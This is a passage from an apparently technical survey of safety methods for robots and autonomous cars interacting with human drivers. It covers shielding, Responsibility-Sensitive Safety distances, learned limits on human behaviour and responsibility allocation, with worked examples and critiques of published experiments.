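Inala and colleagues turn these assumptions into a safety filter, which they call a shield. The robot can use any ordinary controller, even one that ignores people. Before each action, the shield tests whether the robot could still avoid a collision afterwards. If so, the robot takes the action; otherwise, it takes its backup action.

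This scheme, model predictive shielding, comes from *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), where the backup controller must bring the robot to a lasting safe state within a fixed number of steps. Inala and colleagues extend it to encounters in which a human is also acting. They call a state recoverable if, when the robot takes its backup action at every step from then on, the cars stay apart throughout and reach a safe equilibrium within $k$ steps, whatever sequence of actions the human takes from the backup set. A safe equilibrium is a state that the backup actions leave unchanged.

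With cars, the safe equilibria are the states in which both cars are stationary and apart. The cars in the model cannot reverse, and steering does not turn a stationary car, so further braking and steering change nothing. The human's backup set must exclude acceleration, because a human who may accelerate from rest is never in equilibrium. Every test would then fail, and the robot would never set off.

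The human could brake and steer in infinitely many ways, so the computer cannot check each sequence in turn. Instead it follows a whole set of states:

1. It begins with the single state that the robot's planned action would lead to.
2. For each later step, it computes a set that contains every state the cars could reach through backup actions.
3. It rejects the planned action if any state in any of these sets is a collision.
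4. It also rejects the action if, after $k$ steps, the set still contains a state in which a car is moving.

In the example above, $k$ must be at least 4. With $k$ = 3, the human might still be moving at 0.5 when the calculation ends, and the robot would brake for no reason.

Calculating these sets exactly would take too long, so Inala and colleagues use boxes, with a lower and an upper limit for each number in the state. A box usually contains some states that the cars cannot reach. For example, one corner may represent a human who has gone as far forward and as far left as possible, even though turning left reduces how far forward the human can go. The test can therefore reject a recoverable state, but it never accepts an unrecoverable one. These sets are a kind of forward reachable set, but they don't spread over the whole road as a forward planner's do, because a braking human soon stops.

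The shield can sometimes make the robot brake less. Suppose the human is 2.5 metres behind and the robot's controller calls for cutting speed from 2 to 0 in one step, perhaps because the robot has nearly missed a turning. Braking that hard would shrink the gap by 3 metres, so it fails the test. The shield replaces it with gradual braking, which shrinks the gap by 2 metres and leaves half a metre.

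The robot can do all this without a table of V computed in advance. But it considers only one evasive action instead of the best one in each state, so it may reject a manoeuvre that a skilful swerve would have made safe.

### Why does the guarantee hold?

*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual argument for this kind of shield. Every recoverable state is safe, and the backup controller leads from one recoverable state to another. A robot that starts in a recoverable state can therefore always stay in one.

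The argument needs an extra step when a human is involved, because the human may take an action outside the backup set. For instance, they may accelerate when there is plenty of room, and the new state may fail the test. The proof therefore has to use a broader condition: after every robot action, either the state is recoverable or the human has a plan that is safe against everything they anticipate.

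At the start, both cars are at rest and apart, so the state is recoverable. From then on, there are two cases:

- **The human has no safe plan.** The state must then be recoverable, and by assumption the human takes a backup action. The test has already covered that action, so if the robot now takes its own backup action, the state stays recoverable.
- **The human has a safe plan.** They begin to carry it out, possibly by accelerating. The plan is safe against every robot behaviour they anticipate, and gradual braking is one of these. If the robot brakes, the rest of the plan is still safe. The human may switch to another plan, but only to one that is also safe.

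Braking preserves the condition in every case, and the robot does anything else only if the test shows that the result is recoverable. The cars cannot collide while the condition holds, so they never collide.

The theorem can still hold if the robot surprises the human. If the robot cuts in unexpectedly, the test has already confirmed that any backup action by the human will be enough to avoid a collision from there. However, the human must anticipate that the robot may brake afterwards.

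### What does "modulo fault" mean?

Inala and colleagues call a robot's policy "safe modulo fault" if, from any permitted starting state, no collision occurs with any human who satisfies the assumptions. "Modulo" means "leaving aside" in mathematics, so the guarantee doesn't cover collisions in which the human broke one of the assumptions.

The two versions of the paper give these assumptions different meanings. *Safe Human-Interactive Control Modulo Fault* treats them as a standard of conduct. The designer should choose the expected actions so that a person who fails to take them can reasonably be blamed for the accident. (Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also concerns blame, but it restricts the robot's actions.) *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* treats the assumptions as a belief about what people actually do. If a driver runs into a braking robot while reading a message, the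 first meaning implies that the robot behaved correctly and the driver was at fault, while the second implies that the designer's belief about drivers was false.

Earlier work on mobile robots ran into the same question. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof, to compare several definitions of safety. Under "passive safety", the robot must have stopped before any collision. This allows it to stop right in front of a person who can no longer avoid it. "Passive friendly safety" also requires the robot to leave others enough room to stop. If $V$ is the other party's top speed (not the value function), $b_o$ their weakest braking and $\tau$ their longest reaction time, a stationary robot must be farther away than

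$$\frac{V^2}{2b_o} + \tau V .$$

If the human has a top speed of 2, braking of 0.5 and a reaction time of 1, the required distance is 6 metres. When the robot is also moving at 2 and can brake at 1, the distance rises to 12 metres, even if the robot responds immediately, because the human may be coming straight at it.

The two guarantees differ in what the human must do to avoid a collision. Mitsch and colleagues prove that the other party has at least one way to stop without a collision. Inala and colleagues check that every sequence of actions in the human's backup set avoids one, so their guarantee covers a human who brakes gently and steers a little to the left as well as one who does exactly the right thing. However, Mitsch and colleagues explicitly include a reaction time.

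### Simulated drivers and 18 people at a keyboard

Inala and colleagues tested their shield in a driving simulation with three tasks. In one, the robot and the human merged from two lanes into one. In another, they approached an intersection from different directions. In the third, the robot had to turn left across the path of a human driving straight. The two competed to reach their goals, and a run counted as unsafe if the rectangles representing the cars overlapped.

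They compared three controllers. The aggressive controller drove towards its goal as fast as possible and ignored the human. The predictive controller planned ahead, with a reward for progress and a large penalty for collisions, and assumed the human would keep a constant velocity. The third was the aggressive controller with the shield added. The robot's backup action was to brake at a rate of 1 without steering. The human's backup set allowed braking at a rate between 0.5 and 1 while steering up to 18 degrees to either side.

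The simulated humans followed the social force model, which treats a person as being pushed by forces towards their goal and away from walls, other people and the robot. Each result for the simulated humans is an average over 100 simulations. Eighteen real people also took part, using the arrow keys. Inala and colleagues asked them to put safety first but to drive aggressively and try to reach their goal before the robot did. The published results are bar charts, so the table gives their order rather than exact figures.

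| Controller | Unsafe runs, simulated humans | Time to goal, simulated humans | Unsafe runs, real users | Time to goal, real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Very frequent | Shortest | Frequent | Shortest |
| Predictive | Fewer, but not zero | Longest | Fewest | Longest |
| Aggressive with shield | None | Slightly above shortest | Somewhat more than predictive | Well below longest |

In tests with simulated humans, the shield kept a controller that ignored people from ever hitting them, and added little time. But Inala and colleagues had chosen the robot's backup action and the human's backup set to be as aggressive as possible while still keeping the simulated humans safe. The absence of unsafe runs was therefore partly a requirement of the design, and is little evidence of how the shield would cope with drivers it wasn't tuned for.

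The real users were such drivers, and the shield was less safe with them than the predictive controller was, so it must have had some unsafe runs. Inala and colleagues still introduce this result by claiming that their method "ensures safety for real humans". They attribute the unsafe runs to the aggressive settings, and say that more cautious settings, tuned to data from real drivers, could ensure safety in practice. They are more careful in the other version of the paper, where they describe the shield as "almost as safe" as the predictive controller and say that such changes "could further improve safety".

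The explanation is reasonable but limited. If the proof is correct and the software follows it, a collision can happen only when the human breaks an assumption, and aggressive settings rely on assumptions that are easier to break. If the designer assumed braking of at least 0.5, the guarantee doesn't cover a user who brakes at 0.4. A wider backup set would extend it to that user.

However, Inala and colleagues do not report a run with real users and more cautious settings, so the remedy is a prediction. They also do not say which assumption failed. A wider backup set would help if users braked too gently, but not if they misread the situation or were determined to win and so did not brake at all, because the set can't include driving on at full speed. Keyboard users also lose nothing in a crash, which makes the reward of minus infinity less believable for them than for drivers on a real road.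 The collision rate could therefore be lower on a road, although real drivers have distractions that the users did not.

Tuning the shield to data from real drivers would bring back the problem that people may drive differently in a laboratory than on a street. The shield would depend less on data than a learned prediction does, because the designer would need only a lower limit on braking, not a full model of behaviour. But drivers who brake unusually late or lightly are rare, so 18 users are too few to find that limit.

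The safer controller's use of a constant-velocity prediction also weakens the case for the shield, because that method had failed against a curving car in the simulation by Leung and colleagues. But this controller took much longer to reach its goal, so it may have avoided unsafe states largely by hanging back. A fair comparison would slow the shielded robot to the same average time and then count the unsafe runs.

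### Where should the robot stop?

Braking in a straight line is a poor backup action on a motorway or in the middle of a junction. Inala and colleagues therefore tried two other backup actions, but only with simulated humans.

On a two-lane highway with a human joining from a slip road, the robot's backup action was to pull over to the shoulder. The shielded robot had no unsafe runs and was much faster than the predictive controller. In the left-turn task, part of the intersection was a no-stop zone, where the backup action was to drive on until the robot had cleared the intersection and then brake. The robot was always safe with both the original shield and the new one. With the original, it sometimes stopped in the intersection. With the new one, it never stopped there but took slightly longer to reach its goal.

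The pull-over manoeuvre still depends on the drivers behind. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) proves mathematically that an automated car can pull over across several lanes without a collision even if other cars change speed. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that no other car hits the automated car from behind, which the paper justifies on the grounds that the automated car would not be responsible for such a collision.

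The choice of backup action also affects which plans the robot can carry out. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparative review, criticises shields of this type for judging the robot's usual controller only through the backup manoeuvre. The shield tests what happens if the robot takes one more step and then brakes, but not what happens if it carries on as planned. Suppose the robot could cross well ahead of an approaching car, but would be in that car's path if it stopped halfway. The test rejects the crossing even though the plan didn't include stopping. A backup action that drives through the intersection avoids this mistake, but the designer has to foresee each such situation and write an action for it.

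### Drivers who look away or react late

Real drivers have accidents, and Inala and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their model. By their account, either the driver could have acted safely but didn't, perhaps from not seeing the other car, or the other car did something the driver had not anticipated. They connect the second case with aggressive driving, such as cutting in or ignoring the possibility that someone ahead will brake.

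Stating this openly does not protect anyone. In the braking example, a driver who looks away for three steps covers 6 metres before starting to brake, so the robot needs a gap of more than 8 metres instead of 2. If the gap is 7 metres, the driver hits the robot even though it is stationary and has behaved exactly as the theorem requires. Under the hostile model, that gap would have counted as dangerous from the beginning.

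Reaction time is an easier problem. Inala and colleagues say they allow the human reasonable time to slow down and stop, though their formula has the human respond in the next step. They also say the approach extends easily to sets of actions that change over time. A designer could use this to assume that the human doesn't brake at all in the first step, which would raise the necessary gap from 2 metres to 4. The increase is modest because nearly all attentive drivers react within a limited time, though an inattentive driver may take any amount of time to react.

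A human who misjudges the robot is harder to deal with. The theorem requires only that the human allows for gradual braking. Inala and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that drivers sometimes stop in the road to let passengers in or out, so others should be ready for it. They do not expect anyone to swerve or speed up to avoid the robot. But a driver following a robot towards a green light may well assume that it will carry on. If the robot then brakes for something the driver cannot see, the driver has not allowed for the action on which the guarantee depends. The designer can choose a gentler backup action, which is easier to anticipate and gives the driver more time to react, but the robot then needs more room in front of it.

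### Who has to give way?

A robot that knows others will brake can take advantage of them. The shield ensures that the human can avoid a collision, but it doesn't limit how often the human has to do so. In the example, the shield lets the robot move into the lane 2.1 metres ahead of a human travelling at the same speed. If the robot then has to brake, the human must brake at once and ends up 10 centimetres away. This satisfies the guarantee, but few people would want to share a road with such a car.

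In the experiments, the shielded controller tried to reach its goal and ignored the human until the test failed. It may therefore have saved some time by making the human wait. The published comparison gives the robot's time to its goal but not the human's, nor how often or how hard the human had to brake, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

Inala and colleagues reply that the robot stops suddenly in traffic only to avoid an accident, and that a designer can always choose more cautious settings. The most useful of these settings is the lower limit on the human's braking, because it also determines how hard the robot may force the human to brake. At a limit of 0.25, the robot may move in only with at least 6 metres to spare, so the human can stay safe by braking gently. A designer can also replace the aggressive controller with one that plans ahead for the shield, as Hu and colleagues'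 planner does, and add a penalty for making other people brake.

Later papers have done more to develop the shield than to check the assumptions about the human. No published test seems to repeat the keyboard experiment with cautious settings, or to measure how often drivers on a real road behave as the maximin objective requires.

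## Can fixed limits on human behaviour replace the full worst case?

A robot that relies on the human's caution depends on what the human believes, and a robot that guards against every possible manoeuvre may hardly be able to enter a roundabout. Between the two, a designer can keep the hostile human of the worst-case game but allow that human fewer actions. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that drivers already think this way. Nobody could drive while preparing for the extreme worst case, so people make reasonable assumptions about how badly others might behave. In the notation of the lane-change example, the robot solves

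$$\max_{u_R}\ \min_{u_H \in \mathcal{R}(x)}\ g(u_R, u_H),$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of human actions that the designer considers reasonable in state $x$. The designer fixes this set before the robot drives. It can come from a rule about how people ought to drive or from recordings of how they do drive, and the two do not always agree.

### A following distance, term by term

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye, starts from five common-sense rules. The first is not to hit someone from behind. To calculate a safe following distance from this rule, suppose the human ahead suddenly brakes as hard as the rule allows. The robot, which may be accelerating when the braking starts, takes a response time $\rho$ to react, then brakes at no less than a minimum rate until it stops.

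Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second and the robot takes 0.5 seconds to respond. The robot accelerates at no more than 2 metres per second squared while it responds and then brakes at 4 or more. The human brakes at no more than 8.

During the response time, the robot covers $v_r\rho = 10$ metres at its original speed, plus $\tfrac12 a\rho^2 = 0.25$ metres because it is accelerating. It is now travelling at $v_r + \rho a = 21$ metres per second, and braking from that speed takes $21^2/(2\times4) = 55.1$ metres. The human's car stops after $20^2/(2\times8) = 25$ metres, which reduces the gap the robot needs. Altogether,

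$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 = 40.4 \text{ metres}.$$

If the result is negative, the formula sets it to zero. At 20 metres per second, 40.4 metres is a gap of two seconds, about what driving instructors recommend.

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Whose behaviour it concerns | Distance needed |
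|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.4 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | Human | 45.4 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | Human | 65.4 m |
| Robot brakes at 6 m/s² or more | Robot | 22.0 m |
| Robot never accelerates while responding | Robot | 35.0 m |
| Response time of 1 second | Robot | 56.5 m |

Most of the 40.4 metres comes from caution about the robot itself. The designer can test the robot's brakes and response time and make sure they meet the assumed figures. But the robot cannot enforce the limit of 8 on the human's braking, or know what the brakes of the car ahead can do.

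The proof also requires the robot's minimum braking to be weaker than the human's maximum. Otherwise the cars can be closest while both are still moving, and the formula gives too small a distance because it compares only where they stop. For example, suppose a robot travelling at 30 metres per second immediately brakes at 10 metres per second squared, behind a human travelling at 20 who brakes at 5. The stopping distances are 45 and 40 metres, so the formula gives a gap of 5 metres. But the robot closes by 10 metres before their speeds match, so it would hit the human's car from any gap up to 10 metres.

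In *Minimum safe distance*, Braun (2018) corrected a small error in the original version of the derivation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a proof in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that cars following the rule do not collide in the lengthwise direction. The proof covers only the model, so the project also generated Python code to measure how far a simulated car departs from it.

### Cut-ins and drifting cars

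Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when both distances are unsafe, and the distance that became unsafe last determines what each car must do. Suppose a human in the next lane is 15 metres ahead of the robot at the same speed. The lengthwise distance is already unsafe because it is less than 40.4 metres, but the situation is not dangerous while the cars stay in their lanes. If the human starts to move across, the sideways distance becomes unsafe last, so the human must stop moving sideways. If the human keeps going and causes a crash, the human is responsible under RSS.

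The sideways distance assumes that each car may accelerate towards the other during the response time, but must then slow its sideways motion to a stop. With invented limits of 0.5 metres per second squared for the drift and 1 for the correction, and a response time of 0.5 seconds, each car moves about 9 centimetres. Cars can therefore travel side by side, which the full worst case often rules out. But a driver reading a message may accelerate sideways at the same rate for two seconds and drift one metre.

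For two cars that meet head-on, the safe distance assumes that both brake, and that the one on the wrong side of the road brakes harder. No distance is enough if an oncoming driver never brakes. If both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before, and brake at 3 and 4 metres per second squared, they need about 149 metres. A limit on how hard the car ahead can brake only excludes some extreme behaviour, whereas the head-on rule also requires the human to act, as do the backup actions in the shield by Inala and colleagues.

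### When the front car brakes too hard

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that if the front car brakes harder than the assumed maximum, the proof no longer holds and the cars may crash. Suppose the robot follows at exactly 40.4 metres and the human brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. If the robot accelerates during its response time and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary car at 6.3 metres per second (23 km/h).

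However, the robot is allowed to do better than its minimum. If it holds its speed while it responds and then brakes at 6 m/s², it stops 17 metres short of the human's car. The margin in the robot's own figures can therefore make up for an error about the human, unless the robot uses it up by driving at the limit on a wet road.

Even when people have already broken the other rules, RSS requires a robot to avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* gives the example of an object that suddenly appears in the car's path, where the car should veer into the next lane even if that breaks lane rules. To plan the escape, the robot assumes that the other car will keep its current acceleration until it stops. This is a single prediction rather than the worst case, and it resembles the constant-velocity prediction that failed against a curving car in the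 X1 simulations. The protection is therefore weakest when the human has already done something unreasonable and may do something else next.

### Who sets the numbers?

Under RSS, a driver who responds improperly to a dangerous situation is responsible for the resulting crash, and a front driver who brakes harder than the assumed maximum has responded improperly. This maximum therefore determines both how closely the robot may follow and who is at fault. If a manufacturer lowers it from 10 to 8, its robot can follow 5 metres closer, and crashes caused by braking at 9 become the front driver's responsibility, even if that driver braked for a child.

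Under this definition of cause, Mobileye's claim in *Implementing the RSS Model on* that a car using RSS will "never cause an accident" does not mean that the car will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulation should set the parameters, because these determine what one driver may assume about another. If the assumed maximum braking were unlimited, every driver would have to treat the car ahead as stationary, which normal traffic does not allow. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which restates RSS as obligations and permissions, adds that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts.

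Standards bodies have begun to write down assumptions about human behaviour. IEEE 2846-2022, a standard for safety models in automated driving, identifies the kinds of limits a designer should consider, such as another driver's hardest braking and response time. It makes these assumptions explicit but does not set their values.

ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, uses the same reasoning for robot arms. A robot that shares a space with people can keep far enough away to stop before a person reaches it. Designers usually assume that people approach at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk. If an arm takes half a second to detect someone and stop, the person walks 0.8 metres in that time. If the arm also moves 0.3 metres towards them, the two must start at least 1.1 metres apart, plus a margin for measurement errors and outstretched hands. Someone running at 3 metres per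 second would cover 1.5 metres in that half-second and could reach the arm while it was still moving. An employer can forbid running near the robot, but a car manufacturer has no such authority over other drivers.

RSS rules out all collisions only if everyone follows it. *Vision Zero* (2019) proposes a version for driver-assistance systems, which would brake automatically when a human driver gets too close to the car ahead. This would make human drivers more likely to respect the limits, but mainly the limit on following too closely. It would not stop a driver ahead from braking too hard.

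### Fitting the limits to recorded drivers

A designer can measure what drivers do instead of deciding what is reasonable. *Robust, Informative Human-in-the-Loop Predictions via Empirical Reachable Sets* (Driggs-Campbell, Dong and colleagues, 2017) begins with Volvo's City Safety, which calculates every position the car could reach within the next half-second and checks for obstacles there. The system does this only below 35 miles per hour (56 km/h), because at higher speeds this set of positions becomes so large that the car would intervene constantly.

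Driggs-Campbell and colleagues use data to shrink the set. They shift many recorded trajectories to the same starting point and look for the narrowest band that contains a chosen share of them. A trajectory counts as contained only if all of it lies within the band. At each moment, the band's edges are the highest and lowest positions among the contained trajectories.

Suppose that in ten recordings of lane keeping, nine drivers drift by at most 0.4 metres within three seconds and one drifts by 1.8 metres. A predicted band that must contain all ten extends to 1.8 metres. If the designer allows the method to discard one recording in ten, it discards the driver who drifted 1.8 metres, and the band shrinks to 0.4 metres. The narrower band is much more useful to a planner, but it leaves out the driver most likely to hit the robot.

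Sorting the recordings by situation can help. Driggs-Campbell and colleagues fit a separate band for each driver mode, such as attentive or texting, so that a texting driver's drift need not count as an outlier. The robot then has to know which mode applies. A camera inside a car can monitor its driver, but a robot in the next lane can rarely tell whether that driver is texting.

The paper also tests the method on random numbers from known distributions. For a normal distribution, the method accurately reproduced the band within one standard deviation of the mean, but made some error on the band within two. The paper attributes this to most samples lying near the middle. Safety depends more on accuracy at the edges, since crashes tend to come from behaviour there.

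A related paper, *Data-driven reachability analysis for human-in-the-loop systems* (2017), fits limits on the human's actions instead of a band around whole trajectories, then computes the forward reachable set those limits allow. In a lane-change example, the set had over 85% accuracy and under 25% risk by the paper's own measures. Those figures may be good for a prediction, but they fall far short of a guarantee.

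In *Data-Driven Closed-Loop Reachability Analysis*, Choi, Byeon and Hwang (2025) also use data to compute reachable sets for systems with a human at the controls. They argue that the sets can be too cautious if they don't account for how the person chooses actions.

*Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty* argues that safety-critical uses need the chance of a person leaving the predicted set to be below one in a hundred million, whereas nearly all published methods accept one in a thousand or more. At one in a thousand, a robot car that has a hundred encounters an hour would meet someone who leaves the set every ten hours on average. Most of these people will not collide with the car, but the guarantee does not cover those encounters.

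Rare events are difficult to measure. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make this point about testing whole cars, which they want to cause no more than one fatality in a billion hours of driving. At 30 miles per hour, a billion hours is 30 billion miles, and a car that averages exactly one fatality per billion hours would still have about a 37% chance of completing the test without any. They use this argument in favour of rules. But a rule that assumes the human never brakes harder than 8 is also a claim about rare events if anyone relies on it to prevent crashes, and a proof doesn't make that claim more accurate.

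### Limits that depend on the situation

A fixed limit is the same everywhere, but reasonable behaviour depends on the situation. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared is normal on an empty road but alarming 5 metres behind another car. In *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations*, Leung and colleagues learn a set of human actions that changes with the state, then solve the worst-case game over that set.

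They describe the set with a control barrier function. This is a function $b$ of the state that is zero or above in the states to be kept, and for which there is always an action that satisfies

$$\frac{db}{dt} \ge -\alpha(b).$$

DualShield's filter applies the same kind of condition to the value function $V$. Finding $V$ requires a long calculation, but a designer can write $b$ down directly and then check or assume that a suitable action always exists.

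If $b$ depends only on position, braking does not change $db/dt$ immediately, because it has to change the speed first. The condition therefore has to be applied twice, with two functions $\alpha$, to get a limit on acceleration. Take a robot driving at a steady speed with a human behind it, let $b$ be the gap $g$, and let $c$ be the closing speed. If both functions are simply 0.5 times their input, the human's acceleration $a_H$ must satisfy

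$$a_H \le 0.25\,g - c.$$

At a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the human may accelerate at up to 2.5 metres per second squared. At 12 metres, the human must brake at 2 metres per second squared or more. The value of 0.5 is made up for this example, and the method learns values like it. It looks for the tightest limits that still allow nearly everything careful drivers did. It can learn from safe driving alone because it assumes that safe drivers avoid situations they cannot get out of.

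The recordings show two people in a driving simulator doing the lane-swap task that Leung's group later used to test X1. The limit applies to the two cars jointly, because either driver can do enough to keep the gap safe. This reverses the earlier result about who commits first. When two cars meet at a bridge that is too narrow for both, the one that commits to driving on forces the other to stop. If the robot committed first, the human would have to satisfy the limit, and the robot could count on the human to give way. Leung and colleagues have the human commit first instead. The human must still leave the robot at least one action that satisfies the limit, but the robot has to take it.

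For two cars travelling at 15 to 30 metres per second, looking two seconds ahead, the standard game classified 10.92% of the states on the grid as unsafe, and the game with learned limits classified 9.77%. The unsafe region became noticeably narrower, so that cars alongside the robot in the next lane no longer counted as dangerous. However, 0.15% of the grid went from safe to unsafe even though the human had fewer options, because the limit also restricts the robot's choice of action.

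The percentages are a poor measure of how often a robot would intervene on a real road, because the grid includes cars travelling at motorway speed while pointing up to 72 degrees away from the direction of the road. Leung and colleagues therefore also computed V for recorded, collision-free traffic on the US 101 highway in Los Angeles.

| Assumption about the human | Lowest V | V at the 5th percentile | Median V |
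|---|---|---|---|
| Standard worst case | −0.38 | 0.24 | 4.04 |
| Worst case within learned limits | −0.37 | 0.23 | 4.17 |
| Constant velocity | −0.01 | 0.55 | 4.21 |
| Full braking by both cars | 0.13 | 0.65 | 4.52 |

The learned limits raised the median V slightly but left the lowest values almost unchanged. A safety filter intervenes when V is low, so these limits would probably have prevented few unnecessary interventions on this road. Leung and colleagues did not test this by having a robot drive with the new V.

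They acknowledge that the assurance no longer applies if a person acts outside the learned limits. They suggest adding a detector for unusual behaviour, but by the time it detects any, the robot may already be in a state that was safe only if the person stayed within those limits.

### Dividing the work of avoiding a crash

If two people walk towards each other in a corridor, each usually moves aside a little. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, use a control barrier function to divide the work in this way. They call the function $h$ and base it on the smallest distance the cars would reach within a second if neither driver steered, braked or accelerated. The rate at which $h$ changes is the sum of a part that neither driver controls at that moment and a contribution from each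 driver. With two cars, each driver $i$ has to satisfy

$$\text{contribution}_i + \tfrac12\big(\alpha(h) + \text{uncontrolled part}\big) \ge \gamma_i,$$

where $\gamma_i$ is that driver's responsibility. A value of zero means an even share and a higher one means more work. The two values must add up to at least zero. If both drivers do their part, adding the two conditions gives the full barrier condition, and $h$ stays at or above zero.

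Suppose the term in brackets is −2, so the two drivers together have to contribute at least 2. With an even split, each contributes 1. If the robot's responsibility is 0.5 and the human's is −0.5, the robot contributes 1.5 and the human 0.5. If the human could contribute −3 by steering towards the robot, a robot that plans for the full worst case would have to contribute 5, which may be more than it can.

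Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate $\gamma$ from the road layout and the motion of both cars, using recordings of traffic in Boston's Seaport district. They could not tell from a recording whether a driver braked to avoid a crash or just wanted to slow down, so they chose the highest responsibilities consistent with what the drivers did. The network assigned more responsibility to a following car than to the car ahead, and more to a car waiting at an intersection than to one already crossing.

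They then ran 120 ten-second simulations with the robot's usual controller set to accelerate too much, so that the filter had to correct it.

| Filter | Recorded human driving that breaks its condition | Simulations with a safety violation | Time off the road | Distance covered (score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | 43.99% | 0.833% | 1.48% | 290 |
| Even split | 8.13% | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 |
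| Learned split | 9.51% | 0.833% | 0.54% | 308 |

The first column supports the critics of the full worst case, because the worst-case condition would have ruled out almost half of what real drivers did. The safety column is much weaker evidence. In 120 simulations, the learned split had one violation (0.833%) and the even split had three (2.50%), a difference that could easily be chance. The worst-case filter's single violation probably occurred when no action satisfied its condition, since all three filters could break their conditions in that case.

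If the human contributes less than their share, the sum falls short and the guarantee no longer holds. In the example above, a human who does nothing leaves the total at 1.5 instead of 2. A single lapse may not cause a crash, because $h$ may still be well above zero, but the robot will not make up the difference unless its responsibility changes.

Cosner and colleagues also used the learned values to analyse two crashes. In the first, one car rear-ended another at an intersection, and by their calculation the rear car was at fault. In the second, a car turned onto a road in front of another. The turning car had more responsibility at first, but the other car kept accelerating and, just before the crash, broke its condition by far more than the turning car did. They judged the accelerating car ultimately at fault but acknowledged that this is only one possible interpretation; a court might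 well put more weight on the turn.

Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung (2024), in *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions*, define responsibility by how far people depart from what they wanted to do. Their model picks the two actions that minimise

$$\gamma_1\,\lVert u_1 - u_1^{\text{wanted}}\rVert^2 + \gamma_2\,\lVert u_2 - u_2^{\text{wanted}}\rVert^2$$

while satisfying a shared barrier condition, apart from some small terms that keep the calculation stable. The two weights add up to 1. A driver with a high $\gamma$ pays a high price for changing course and so changes little, which means that a high $\gamma$ stands for low responsibility, the reverse of Cosner's convention. If the drivers need a total correction of 2 and the first has a weight of 0.25, the first corrects by 1.5 and the second by 0.5.

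Remy and colleagues fitted the weights to the same lane-swap recordings that Leung and colleagues used. When a faster car came from behind, the model assigned it less responsibility, because the slower driver usually let it pass. When the cars started side by side at equal speeds, either driver might yield, and the model assigned both an equal share in every state. That share describes the average of these encounters but perhaps no single one. A robot that did only half the work would do too little if the other driver had decided not to yield.

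The method also requires information about what each driver wanted. No recording contains this, so Remy and colleagues wrote a formula for it by hand. They accept losing a safety guarantee because they are analysing behaviour, not controlling a robot. That limits what a designer can take from their results, but it also avoids a problem that arises when a robot uses learned responsibilities to drive.

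Recordings show what people do, which may not be what they should do. In the lane-swap data, the slower driver in front made way for the faster one behind. RSS puts the duty on the car behind, and Cosner's network did the same with the Boston data. The two learned results do not strictly contradict each other, because they use different definitions and traffic. But a robot trained on the lane swaps could learn to make way for anyone who drives fast enough, and drivers who discovered this would have a reason to speed up. If a crash followed, the designer could not simply cite the data as a defence, because the designer chose to treat a habit as a limit.

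## Can the robot update its worst case by watching the human?

If the robot guards against a set of human actions fixed in advance, that set is the same whether a driver is slowing to let the robot through or speeding up to block it. A robot that watches the driver can often tell which is happening, and can then guard against fewer actions in the first case and more in the second. It still plans for the worst case within a limited set of human actions, but it updates that set during the encounter.

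As with fixed limits, a positive V rules out a collision only if the human stays within the set, so the guarantee now depends on the prediction. The robot may notice a wrong prediction a moment later, but by then it may be too late to use the larger set. In the car-following example, a robot with a half-second delay needs a gap of 10 metres if the human brakes at no more than 6 m/s², and 23.3 metres if the human may brake at up to 10 m/s². A robot that is following at 12 metres when it raises the assumed limit from 6 to 10 m/s² is already 11.3 metres too close.

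### Choosing a tube by driving mode

Solving the game takes hours, so a robot cannot solve it again for each new prediction. *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2020) solves it in advance for several sets of human actions. The paper takes predicted trajectories of cars at a T-intersection and a roundabout, calculates about 4,300 pairs of acceleration and turn rate from them, and groups the pairs into six driving modes: slowing down, holding steady, speeding up, turning left, turning right and going round a roundabout. The action bounds for each mode are the most extreme values in its group. A seventh solution uses the car's full physical limits, for behaviour that fits no mode.

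On the road, a predictor forecasts the human's path, the software assigns the forecast to a mode, and a switching filter uses that mode's value function to decide when to take over. The reasoning is that a driver turning left is unlikely to turn right a moment later.

The simulations covered three encounters at each site, each run from 10 or 20 starting positions. The cars came within half a metre of each other 32 times without a safety controller, once with the full worst case and twice with the predicted modes. The predicted modes kept the robot closer to its planned path in five of the six encounters. In one of these, at a roundabout, the average deviation was more than a third smaller. In the sixth encounter, the average deviation was about two-thirds larger because the robot steered towards a kerb to avoid the human, and a separate kerb controller then pushed it further off course.

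The human's car in these simulations drove exactly along the predicted path, so the results show what a robot gains from a perfect prediction, but not what happens when a driver departs from the predicted mode.

### Measuring how well the prediction fits

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, have the robot check its predictions against what the human does. Their robot is a small quadcopter flying through a room where a person is walking. The model assumes that the person prefers actions that lead directly to a goal:

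$$P(u_H \mid x_H;\beta) \propto e^{\beta\, Q(x_H,u_H)}.$$

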